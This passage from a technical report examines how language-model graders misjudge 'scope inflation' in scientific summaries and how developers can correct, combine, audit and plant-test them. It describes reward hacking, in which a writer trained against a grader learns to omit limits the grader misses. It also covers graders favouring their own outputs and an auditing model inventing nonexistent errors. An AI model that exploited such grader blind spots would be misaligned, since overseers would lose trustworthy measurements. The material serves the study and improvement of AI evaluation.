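Now suppose the grader never flags a clean claim but is much better at catching writer B's errors than writer A's.

| | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of scope inflation | 20% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 30% | 70% |
| Reported rate | 6% | 8.4% |
| Corrected with a pooled sensitivity of 50% | 12% | 16.8% |
| Corrected with each writer's own sensitivity | 20% | 12% |

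Writer A inflates more claims but ranks first. Correcting both writers' rates with a single pooled sensitivity can't fix this, because dividing both rates by the same number doesn't change which is larger. For example, if experts labeled equal numbers of inflated claims from both writers, the pooled sensitivity would be 50%, and dividing by it would double the gap from 2.4 to 4.8 points without changing the order. Developers therefore need a separate estimate of sensitivity for each pair of writer and grader.

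A grader with perfect specificity ranks two writers in the wrong order whenever its sensitivity is higher for the writer who inflates less and the ratio of the two sensitivities exceeds the ratio of the true inflation rates. When the true rates are close, a small difference in sensitivity is enough. For example, if two writers inflate 12% and 11% of their claims and the grader detects 55% and 61% of those errors, respectively, it reports rates of 6.6% and 6.7%.

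The difference in the table is large but plausible. The odds of a miss are 5.4 times as high for A as for B, which is within the range Jin and colleagues found when they compared models' leniency towards their own wrong answers with their leniency towards other models'. Kim and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in their simulation, where models from the grader's own company gained the most.

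*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two graders marked responses by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology exam questions with known answers. Both graders were much better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones for Qwen (J of 0.38 and 0.53) than for Gemma (0.09 and 0.18).

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
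|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The shared correction made the mistake worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but produced intervals about 100 points wide, because the correction divides by J, which was close to zero. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction again gave Qwen a clear lead, even though a check had found no significant difference in J.

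Rankings can also change with the grader. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge the same 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers, which users had voted on, and rank the nine chatbots. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered only 2 of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots differently from the voters. GPT-6 Luna, which strongly favoured Anthropic's chatbots, ordered 15 differently.

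Collecting more verdicts did not solve this. Voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of chatbots. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to settle on the voters' choice in 16 of those pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed in 8. The study measured preferences, and voters can be wrong, so it does not show how rankings of faithfulness would change.

High agreement with experts does not guarantee a correct ranking either. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that a grader with an agreement rate of *r* can misstate a writer's score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two writers only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). The hypothetical grader with a kappa of 0.87 has an agreement rate of 94.4%, so the scores would have to differ by more than 11.2 points.

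They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses. Suppose a grader marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and is right on 80 of 100 questions. One writer gets the same 80 right plus 10 more, and another gets those 80 plus 15 more. The grader marks the extra correct answers wrong and the errors it shares with the writers right, so the writer with 90 correct answers scores 90 and the writer with 95 scores 85.

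### Combining many verdicts with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, corrects a reported rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Applied to grading, it has four steps:

1. The grader checks a large number of the writer's claims.
2. Experts label a small random sample of claims by the same writer, and the grader checks those too.
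3. Researchers subtract the grader's error rate in the sample from the experts'.
4. They add the difference to the grader's rate on the large set.

The grader flags 6% of writer A's claims as inflated in the large set. If experts find 120 inflated claims in a sample of 600 and the grader flagged 36 of them, the experts' rate in the sample is 20% and the grader's is 6%. Adding that 14-point difference to the 6% from the large set gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

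The method makes no assumptions about the model that supplies the verdicts. A blind spot in the grader widens the interval around the estimate but does not bias it, provided that the sample is random and the experts are right. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader's verdicts less weight when they correlate poorly with the experts' labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true lead.

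Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead keep Rogan and Gladen's correction and add a confidence interval. The interval allows for chance variation both in the benchmark and in the expert-labelled set. (They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is specificity here.)

Lee and colleagues' method allows the labelled set to contain a different share of errors from the benchmark. Researchers could therefore fill the set with inflated claims, which are rare in a random sample. Basic prediction-powered inference would be biased with such a set. But Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the grader catches errors at the same rate in both sets. This assumption fails if the labelled claims come from a different writer, or if they contain planted errors that are easier to spot than natural ones.

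*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and offers a version for graders whose performance varies by kind of output.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than Rogan and Gladen's correction when the labelled claims are a random sample. The table applies the published variance formulas to writers A and B, with 600 expert labels per writer and practically unlimited grader verdicts.

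| 95% interval, in percentage points | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | ±3.2 | ±2.6 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±5.5 | ±1.8 |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 | ±1.5 |

For writer A, the correction gives a less precise estimate than the experts' error counts alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real graders. On chatbot comparisons, none of seven models was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

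### How much expert work a grader can save

PPI++ makes the 600 labels for writer A worth about 800, and those for writer B worth about 1,800. Dorner and colleagues prove that savings of this kind have a ceiling. Their theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts and makes three main assumptions:

- Experts label a random sample of the writer's output.
- The estimate is unbiased and does not rely on a model of how individual prompts affect the scores.
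- The grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the writer is right.

Under these conditions, a grader can at best halve the number of expert labels researchers need, however many verdicts it produces.

The third assumption is meant to describe a new model that is better at its task than the grader is at judging it. A grader that passes every claim agrees with the experts only on the clean claims. For scope inflation, the assumption holds when the real grader agrees with the experts no more often than that, which happens when its false alarms are at least as common as the errors it catches.

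That can easily be true of rare errors. The hypothetical grader with a kappa of 0.87 caught 12 of 40 widened claims and wrongly flagged 13 of 660 clean ones. If we set the fabricated claims aside, the theorem applies, and the actual saving is far below the ceiling. The most that any unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels is

1 / (1 − r²)

where *r* is now the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. For this grader, the result is 1.14, which saves about 12% of the labels.

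The theorem's ceiling of two does not apply to writers A and B, because their grader raises no false alarms. The correlation formula still applies and gives 1.34 for A and 3.05 for B. The grader therefore saves less work on A, whose errors it misses more often, than on B.

In experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, yes-or-no verdicts gave gains above two only when the best models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the grader gave probabilities instead, the gain also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was only a little less accurate than the grader. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings on tasks where checking is substantially easier than writing. It is unclear whether that is true of scope.

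### How many inflated claims experts need to label

Some developers will still want to use Rogan and Gladen's correction, for example because they already have a collection of inflated claims by the writer in question. If the grader raises no false alarms and has checked a very large number of claims, Lee and colleagues' variance formula reduces to

95% interval ≈ ±1.96 × p × √[(1 − sensitivity) / (sensitivity × m)]

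where *m* is the number of inflated claims that experts have labelled.

| Inflated claims labelled, per writer | Writer A (true rate 20%) | Writer B (true rate 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±12.0 points | ±3.1 points |
| 50 | ±8.5 points | ±2.2 points |
| 100 | ±6.0 points | ±1.5 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | ±1.1 points |
| 400 | ±3.0 points | ±0.8 points |

To have an 80% chance of showing that A is worse than B, researchers would need about 120 inflated claims from each writer. To find that many in random samples, they would have to label about 600 of A's claims and 1,000 of B's.

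Even rare false alarms add to the uncertainty. If the grader's specificity were 98% and researchers had to estimate it from the 480 clean claims in A's sample, the interval for A would widen from ±5.5 to ±6.9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning the sample size with that method.

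These numbers are for each pair of writer and grader, so a leaderboard with twenty writers would need twenty such sets of labels.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers can also use a grader's verdicts to train a writing model, by rewarding the claims that the grader passes. This training does not discourage the errors that the grader misses.

Suppose a writer produces 1,000 claims, of which 50 wrongly omit a trial's duration and 50 wrongly omit the participants' age range. The grader catches 80% of the missing durations but only 10% of the missing age ranges. Training removes most of the first error and leaves the second unchanged:

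| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missing duration | 50 | 10 |
| Missing age range | 50 | 50 |
| Claims flagged | 45 | 13 |
| Overall sensitivity | 45% | 22% |

The reported error rate falls by 71%, while the true rate falls by only 40%. Correcting the new score with the old sensitivity would give an estimate of 29 remaining inflated claims, when there are actually 60. Experts would therefore have to measure sensitivity again after training.

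The second error could also become more common. If each flag lowers the writer's score by one point, leaving out an age range lowers it by 0.1 points on average. Any reward for brevity larger than that would encourage the writer to leave it out.

One defence is to average the scores of several graders. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses when this works, treating each score as the sum of the answer's true quality and the grader's error. Averaging reduces errors that differ between graders, but not an error they all share.

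They also prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If three graders each give a summary 8 out of 10, its true quality could be 8, or it could be 5 and all three overrated it by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so distinguishing the cases requires outside evidence, such as expert labels.

Their other main result concerns selection. A writer produces *K* answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest average score wins. The winner tends to be an answer that the graders overrate. Under the paper's assumptions about how errors are distributed, the expected loss of quality compared with the best available answer is at most

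2 × √(2v × log K)

where *v* reflects the spread of the error in the average score. Adding graders reduces *v*, but not below the part that comes from their shared errors. Going from 4 answers to 64 raises this limit by 73%. It is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab had a very small model write 32 answers to each problem and used the average of five graders' scores to choose one. The chosen answer was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single graders did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated the chosen answers less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not select significantly better answers than averaging.

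This evidence is about choosing between finished answers, not about training. Afrin and Shihab ran a small training experiment, but three runs were too few to show whether their method helped. Their guarantees do not cover training in which the writer keeps adapting to the grader and the grader's errors change as a result. They also did not study scope inflation.

Kumar and colleagues tested a use of graders that falls between selection and training, in which a model revises its answers using a grader's feedback. The answers had to satisfy a list of constraints that the grader could not see. The share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%, and each further round of feedback lowered it. When the model was told to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%. In the main experiment the grader could not see the task at all, but feedback from a grader that saw the request without the constraints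 lowered the share nearly as much. A grader that checks summaries without the passage that states the age range also lacks information it needs, though nobody has tested whether its feedback would make scope inflation worse.

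## Ways to make graders fail differently from writers

Expert labels can correct a benchmark's error rate, but the grader still misses the same claims. To catch more of them, developers can add graders, change what a grader reads, or change its task. Each remedy addresses a different possible reason for a missed error, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than checking scope.

### Panels of graders

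In a panel, several models grade the same text and the majority verdict counts. Verga and colleagues proposed this in 2024, hoping that models from different developers would make different mistakes, so the majority could outvote each model's errors. Kohli (2026) notes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that Verga and colleagues' panels of smaller models beat single large graders on six datasets.

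Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 gives the idea a mathematical basis. If every voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

Kohli tested whether graders are independent enough for this to work. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely of two explanations. Kohli scored each response against the majority answer of 100 people for that item.

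On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula that reduced ten graders to 3.5 in Hossain and colleagues' study gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

so the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five models already provide nearly two effective votes.

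| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction, and on two datasets it did worse than its best member. The prediction already allows for each model's error rates on easier and harder items, so shared difficulty explains only part of the shortfall. When all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

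Choosing models from different developers did not help much. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, and a panel with the best model from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes.

Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes. One estimated each model's pattern of errors from the votes alone, and another gave more weight to models that had been accurate on other items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which used the correlations between models to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on a set of preference judgements but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

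People's errors are correlated too, but apparently less so. Kohli estimates that ten human raters provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison probably favors people, because Kohli drew ten answers at random from the 100 for each item, which captures the effect of hard items but not of raters who share a background. It also probably favors them because the human majority defined the right answer.

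The task was textual inference, which is similar to checking a summary, but it did not test scope. On the items that all nine models got wrong, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", although people chose that label for only 16.5% of all items. The models seem to have shared a loose idea of what counts as a contradiction. If they also share a loose idea of what counts as a fair paraphrase, a panel of them will accept the same generics.

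Majority voting has another drawback when most graders miss an error. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority worse. Take the grader from the first worked example, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, and suppose that nine such graders were fully independent:

| Rule for flagging a claim | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 40% | 90% |
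| At least five of nine flag it | 27% | 99.9% |
| At least three of nine flag it | 77% | 95% |
| Any of the nine flags it | 99% | 39% |

A majority vote would catch fewer widened claims than one grader. A threshold of three would be better than one grader on both measures, but the gain would be smaller with real graders because they overlap. Since Chen and colleagues' graders did not react to most widened claims, a panel that checks scope should probably use a low threshold and send the flagged claims to an expert.

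Panels work best against self-preference, because the writer's own model has only one vote and developers can leave it out. They also help when only one or two members have a blind spot. They do little about limits that nearly every model overlooks, and Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement among graders cannot reveal an error they all share. A panel of nine also costs roughly nine times as much as one grader of the same price.

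Graders that work in different ways may overlap less in their errors than models from different developers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied numbers in papers written by AI research agents. They built a rule-based program that traces each number to the agent's result files, using the surrounding words to identify the right experiment. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. A language model with the same evidence recognized more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many numbers from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

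The program certified only 23% of the numbers, though most of the rest were traceable too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend using the two together and sending uncertified numbers to a person. A similar program could easily check whether a summary repeats a trial's dose and duration, but not whether the conclusion stays within them.

### What the grader reads

A grader may miss a dropped limit because it hasn't seen the source that states the limit. Kumar and colleagues tested three models on the same 1,100 human-labeled claims with and without the source. The models' balanced accuracy was 57 to 59% without the source and 78 to 80% with it. The most expensive model did far worse without the source than the cheapest did with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

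Access to the source therefore mattered much more than the choice of grader. With the source, the three models were within 2 points of one another. The choice of grader may matter more for widened claims. All of Chen and colleagues' graders had the evidence, but the most sensitive reacted to six times as many widened claims as the least sensitive.

Extra material can also do harm. Many developers already have a reference summary written by a person, and may give it to the grader as a guide. Kumar and colleagues tried this on news summaries:

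| What the grader read with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 57% |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 77% |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 62% |

Giving the grader a reference summary as its only aid worked no better than giving it no aid. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader compares the summary it is grading with the reference because this is easier than searching the article, and then rejects correct sentences that the reference leaves out. A reference answer did help when a question had only one right answer.

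The damage came from false alarms, and the grader found more errors with the reference than with the article alone. For scope inflation, the effect may depend on what the reference keeps. A reference that states the 26 weeks could help the grader notice when a summary drops them, but a reference that also drops them could make the omission look normal. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Kumar and colleagues split each answer into claims, ran the small entailment model mentioned earlier on pairs of claims and source sentences, and assembled the results into a graph. On answers based on supplied documents, this method found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. This performance was mostly due to the graph, since the same entailment model found only 64% of the errors when it was simply run on pairs.

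The method was close to chance on summaries, flagging 96% of the unfaithful ones but also 92% of the faithful ones. A method of this kind may well make different errors from a language model, but it is of little use for research summaries, where paraphrase is normal and scope inflation is common.

Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, wrote down and then tested 81 predictions. Of these, 32 met their numerical targets and 50 were correct about the direction. They report every failure. Their comparison with and without the source is more reliable than their figures on news summaries, because it uses human labels, while the news figures rely on a small language model to decide whether each complaint matched a real error. Repeated runs did reproduce the effect of the reference summary, however.

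Giving the grader the full source requires little beyond the extra text, and it addresses general insensitivity when the cause is missing evidence. A simple refinement is to number the source's sentences and require the grader to cite one for each complaint. In Kumar and colleagues' test, this reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered the share of errors found by only half a percentage point. Access to the source does not affect self-preference. It also does not remove a shared blind spot, because a grader given a source that says "26 weeks" can still treat the duration as unimportant.

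### Hiding who wrote the text

If a grader favours text that it recognizes as its own, disguising the text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with questions about long stories and articles. Each model answered the questions and gave its reasons, then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders. The researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

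Before the comparison, a separate model replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms. This made graders less likely to recognize the answer, and less likely to choose it when it was wrong. For four models added as a further check, the share of correct verdicts on those questions rose by 3 to 7 percentage points:

| Grader | Original wording | Two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
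| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Worse writing does not seem to explain the change. Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the edit and found no difference in quality. The edits also changed a grader's preferences more for its own answers than for answers it had not written.

The benefit of replacing words is less clear when the grader's own answers are right, because the replacements can reduce votes for good answers as well as bad ones. Across all the questions with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of nine models but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which was one of the models most likely to choose its own wrong answers.

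Roytburg and colleagues reran this experiment with the control described earlier. Of three models, only Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own errors, by 6.5 points. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were 6 to 8 points less likely to choose their own wrong answers than other models'. For those two, the control found no bias for the synonyms to reduce.

Mahbub and Feng then disguised the answers more thoroughly by having the grader paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both were in the grader's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style, the graders seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

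This result shows a limit of disguising authorship when graders check for widened claims. A grader that treats a trial's duration as unimportant will accept a summary that omits it, regardless of whose wording it uses. Hiding authorship therefore addresses self-preference but not a shared blind spot or general insensitivity.

Having a model reword each summary before grading takes only one extra call per summary, but even small edits are risky when scope is the issue, because replacing "most" with "many" changes what a summary claims. For a faithfulness check, it is simpler to use a grader from a different model family than the writer and leave out any label that says who wrote the summary.

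### Asking the grader to look for limits

A grader that looks only for support will tend to find it. One remedy is to assign the opposite task, as Singha Roy and colleagues do with a "skeptic" agent that searches for evidence limiting or contradicting a claim. This addresses general insensitivity, since the grader is told to look for limits instead of having to notice them unprompted. It also at least doubles the amount of searching. If the agent belongs to the same model family as the writer, it may still pass over limits that the writer treated as unimportant.

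Clearer instructions take little effort to add. Zhang and colleagues told their grader to decide whether a claim overstates a point in the quoted evidence or adds a new one and, when in doubt, to choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit. They also told it not to penalize a claim for omitting a condition already stated in the user's question. That exception is sensible because, if someone asks about a 26-week trial, an answer that doesn't repeat the duration may still be about those 26 weeks.

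*SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims against tables and figures, has separate rules for different qualifiers. It checks claims with words such as "all", "every" and "only" strictly, because one counterexample makes them false. It judges claims with softer words, such as "usually", by the main trend in the data. These rules are useful for claims with qualifiers, but they don't apply to a generic such as "Dulaglutide is effective", which has none.

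Naming the possible errors can also make a grader raise more false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues gave a grader a list of 25 types of requirement instead of the instructions that the text had to follow, the share of violations it found rose by 7.7 points, but its false alarm rate rose by 19.

### Comparing scope field by field

A stricter method would record the scope of the source and the scope of the claim separately, then compare them, so that the grader doesn't decide which limits matter. This is a proposal, since no one appears to have published a test of this exact method on scope inflation.

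1. A model reads only the source and records the population, comparator, dose, duration, tense and certainty of the finding, quoting the words for each.
2. In a separate call, a model reads only the claim and fills in the same fields. It writes "not stated" where the claim has nothing.
3. The tense and wording determine how to read the gaps. If the claim reports what happened in this trial, a missing dose means the doses in the trial. If the claim is general, a missing dose means any dose.
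4. A program or a third call compares the fields and flags the claim if any field is broader or more certain than in the source.

Keeping the first two steps apart is important because a model that has just read "26 weeks" may silently add it to the claim, as a charitable reader would. Showing the model only the claim prevents this.

Applied to the summary of the dulaglutide trial, and using the abstract's conclusion as the source, the comparison would look like this:

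| Field | Source | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | youths with type 2 diabetes | youths with type 2 diabetes | same |
| Comparator | placebo | not stated | missing |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg weekly | any | broader |
| Duration | 26 weeks | any | broader |
| Tense | past | present | general claim |
| Certainty | no hedge | no hedge | same |

The method would flag the summary for omitting dose and duration, but not "In this trial, dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in youths", which also omits both.

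The example also exposes several weaknesses. The six fields don't cover the other treatments patients were taking, so the method would miss that omission. They also have no place for "safe", a new claim that needs an ordinary check for support. The population matches only because the source is the abstract's conclusion. If the first model used the methods section, it would also record the limits on age and body-mass index, and the claim would be too broad. Developers would therefore have to decide beforehand which parts of a source set the limits.

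In principle, this design addresses all three explanations. A blank field makes an omission visible, which should reduce general insensitivity. The grader doesn't choose which of the listed limits matter, so it has less chance to repeat the writer's judgement. By the final step, little of the writer's style remains for the grader to favour. The design works less well for limits outside the list, and a model that overlooks a limit may also fail to extract it.

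The closest existing test is *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It contains 345 plain-language summaries of 115 randomized trials, written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca. Two senior medical students rated how accurately each summary described the trial's population, intervention, comparator, outcomes and findings. GPT-4 then graded the summaries in two ways. It either rated each summary directly against the abstract, or first extracted those elements from both texts and then compared them.

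The table shows the rank correlation between GPT-4's average score for a summary and the experts' rating of each element. A correlation of 1 means that both put the summaries in the same order.

| Expert rating | Direct grading | Extraction first |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Intervention | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Comparator | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Outcomes | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Findings | 0.52 | 0.49 |
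| Average of all five | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Extraction helped somewhat with comparators and made little difference elsewhere. Agreement on the findings, where scope inflation usually occurs, fell slightly. This is weak support for the proposal, but it is not a close test. GPT-4 is an old model, and the elements did not include separate fields for duration, tense or certainty. The students also rated whether a summary described the population accurately, not whether its conclusion was limited to that population. A summary could therefore be rated accurate for describing the patients correctly in its first sentence, even if it generalized to everyone in its last.

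When Kumar and colleagues asked a grader to restate a long source before judging a summary, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful. Dey and Collomosse found that breaking claims into parts also sometimes lowered accuracy, so a field-by-field grader should also check the complete claim against the source.

Existing tools could supply parts of the method. Abu Ahmad and colleagues used an automatic estimator that scores a sentence's certainty from 1 to 6, and it could fill the last field. They averaged the scores over a whole response, but scoring only the conclusion would make more sense here. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) has a model state the scope of a question and the scope of the evidence before it decides whether the evidence is complete enough to answer. Recording both scopes lets researchers see whether a wrong verdict began with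 a misread question, misread evidence or a bad comparison.

The field method takes a moderate number of calls because one reading of each source serves all its summaries. For eight writers and 200 sources, with one conclusion per summary, direct grading takes 1,600 calls. The field method takes 1,800, with 200 for the sources and 1,600 for the claims, or 3,400 if a model also makes the comparison. Testing the method would also take few resources. Researchers could run the same models on Chen and colleagues' edits, with and without the fields, and see whether the fields make them react to more of the inflated claims but not more of the harmless edits.

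### Planting known errors

Planted errors measure a grader's failures but do not reduce them. Developers mix claims they know are too broad into the grader's normal work and count how many it flags. This gives early warning if a new version of the grader becomes less sensitive, but it mainly reveals general insensitivity. To look for a blind spot that the grader shares with the writer, developers would have to plant two sets of omissions, one that the grader's own model tends to make and one that it doesn't, and compare the grader's miss rates on both sets with another grader's.

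*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an automated way to plant errors in papers. A program finds suitable places in a paper, and a language model writes errors plausible in the paper's field. The errors go through two rounds of checks, the second by another model, before a program inserts them. To plant scope inflation, the program could look for sentences that state a dose, duration or population, and the model could remove that detail.

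The checks are the weak point because a checking model may reject the planted errors that graders miss, as Chen and colleagues' first checking model did. People therefore have to confirm the errors, which takes the most effort.

Developers also have to keep the grader's own verdicts. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang, 2026) audited a synthetic workflow for handing over patients in Japanese care services. The workflow's records contained 69 planted errors but no independent grader output for them. The available figures showed how many proposed errors people had confirmed, so they can't be used to estimate how many a grader would catch.

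Counting flags is not enough either, because graders can invent errors. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted 450 errors in 150 papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find 180 of them, in single papers and in batches of increasing size. As the batches grew, the model began to report errors that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues recommend using small batches and automatically checking every reported error against the text. For scope inflation, a flag should count only if the grader names the missing limit and that limit is in the source.

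These planted errors were typos, reversed meanings and absurd insertions, which are much easier to recognize than a missing age range. A high score on such a test would therefore be weak evidence that a grader can detect scope inflation.

### Expert audits of what the grader passed

Experts often review only the claims that a grader flags, because only those need a decision. They find false alarms this way, but not the inflated claims that the grader missed. To find those, experts also have to read a random sample of the claims that the grader passed.

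Suppose a grader checks 10,000 claims and flags 400. Experts read all 400 and confirm that 150 are too broad. They also read 600 of the 9,600 claims that passed and find 15 that are too broad, or 2.5%. This implies about 240 misses among all the passed claims, so the grader's sensitivity is

150 / (150 + 240) = 38%

with a 95% interval of about 28 to 51%, from the uncertainty in the 2.5%. Without the second sample, the developers would know only that 150 of the 400 flags were correct.

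The audit requires 1,000 expert labels, or about 83 hours of work at five minutes each. A simple random sample of 1,000 claims would give a slightly wider interval, 25 to 54%, and would leave most of the flagged claims unreviewed. The audit's labels can also be used to correct the benchmark's error rate, as long as the calculation accounts for experts having reviewed a larger share of the flagged claims than of the unflagged ones.

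Audits can also show what kind of repair a grader needs. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a grader in a working system that turns questions into database queries. Its agreement with people was moderate on typical cases (kappa of 0.42) and no better than chance on hard ones (0.04). The grader flagged too much, but every new prompt the team tried made it flag too little. Replacing the model worked better, with one replacement reaching a kappa of 0.72. A team that reviewed only flagged items could have mistaken the new prompts for an improvement, because it would have seen fewer false alarms and none of the misses.

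Expert audits help whichever of the three explanations applies, because the expert's verdict does not come from a model. They show which explanation applies only if the developers also record who wrote each summary and whether the grader's model drops the same limit in its own summaries. Each audited miss can then be used in the crossed analysis described earlier.

The auditors need to be specialists. Laypeople were less wary of generics in the survey by Peters and colleagues, so they may pass claims that a specialist would question. Auditors should also read the source and note its limits before they see the summary. Otherwise, like the grader, they may overlook a missing duration because nothing in the summary reminds them of it.
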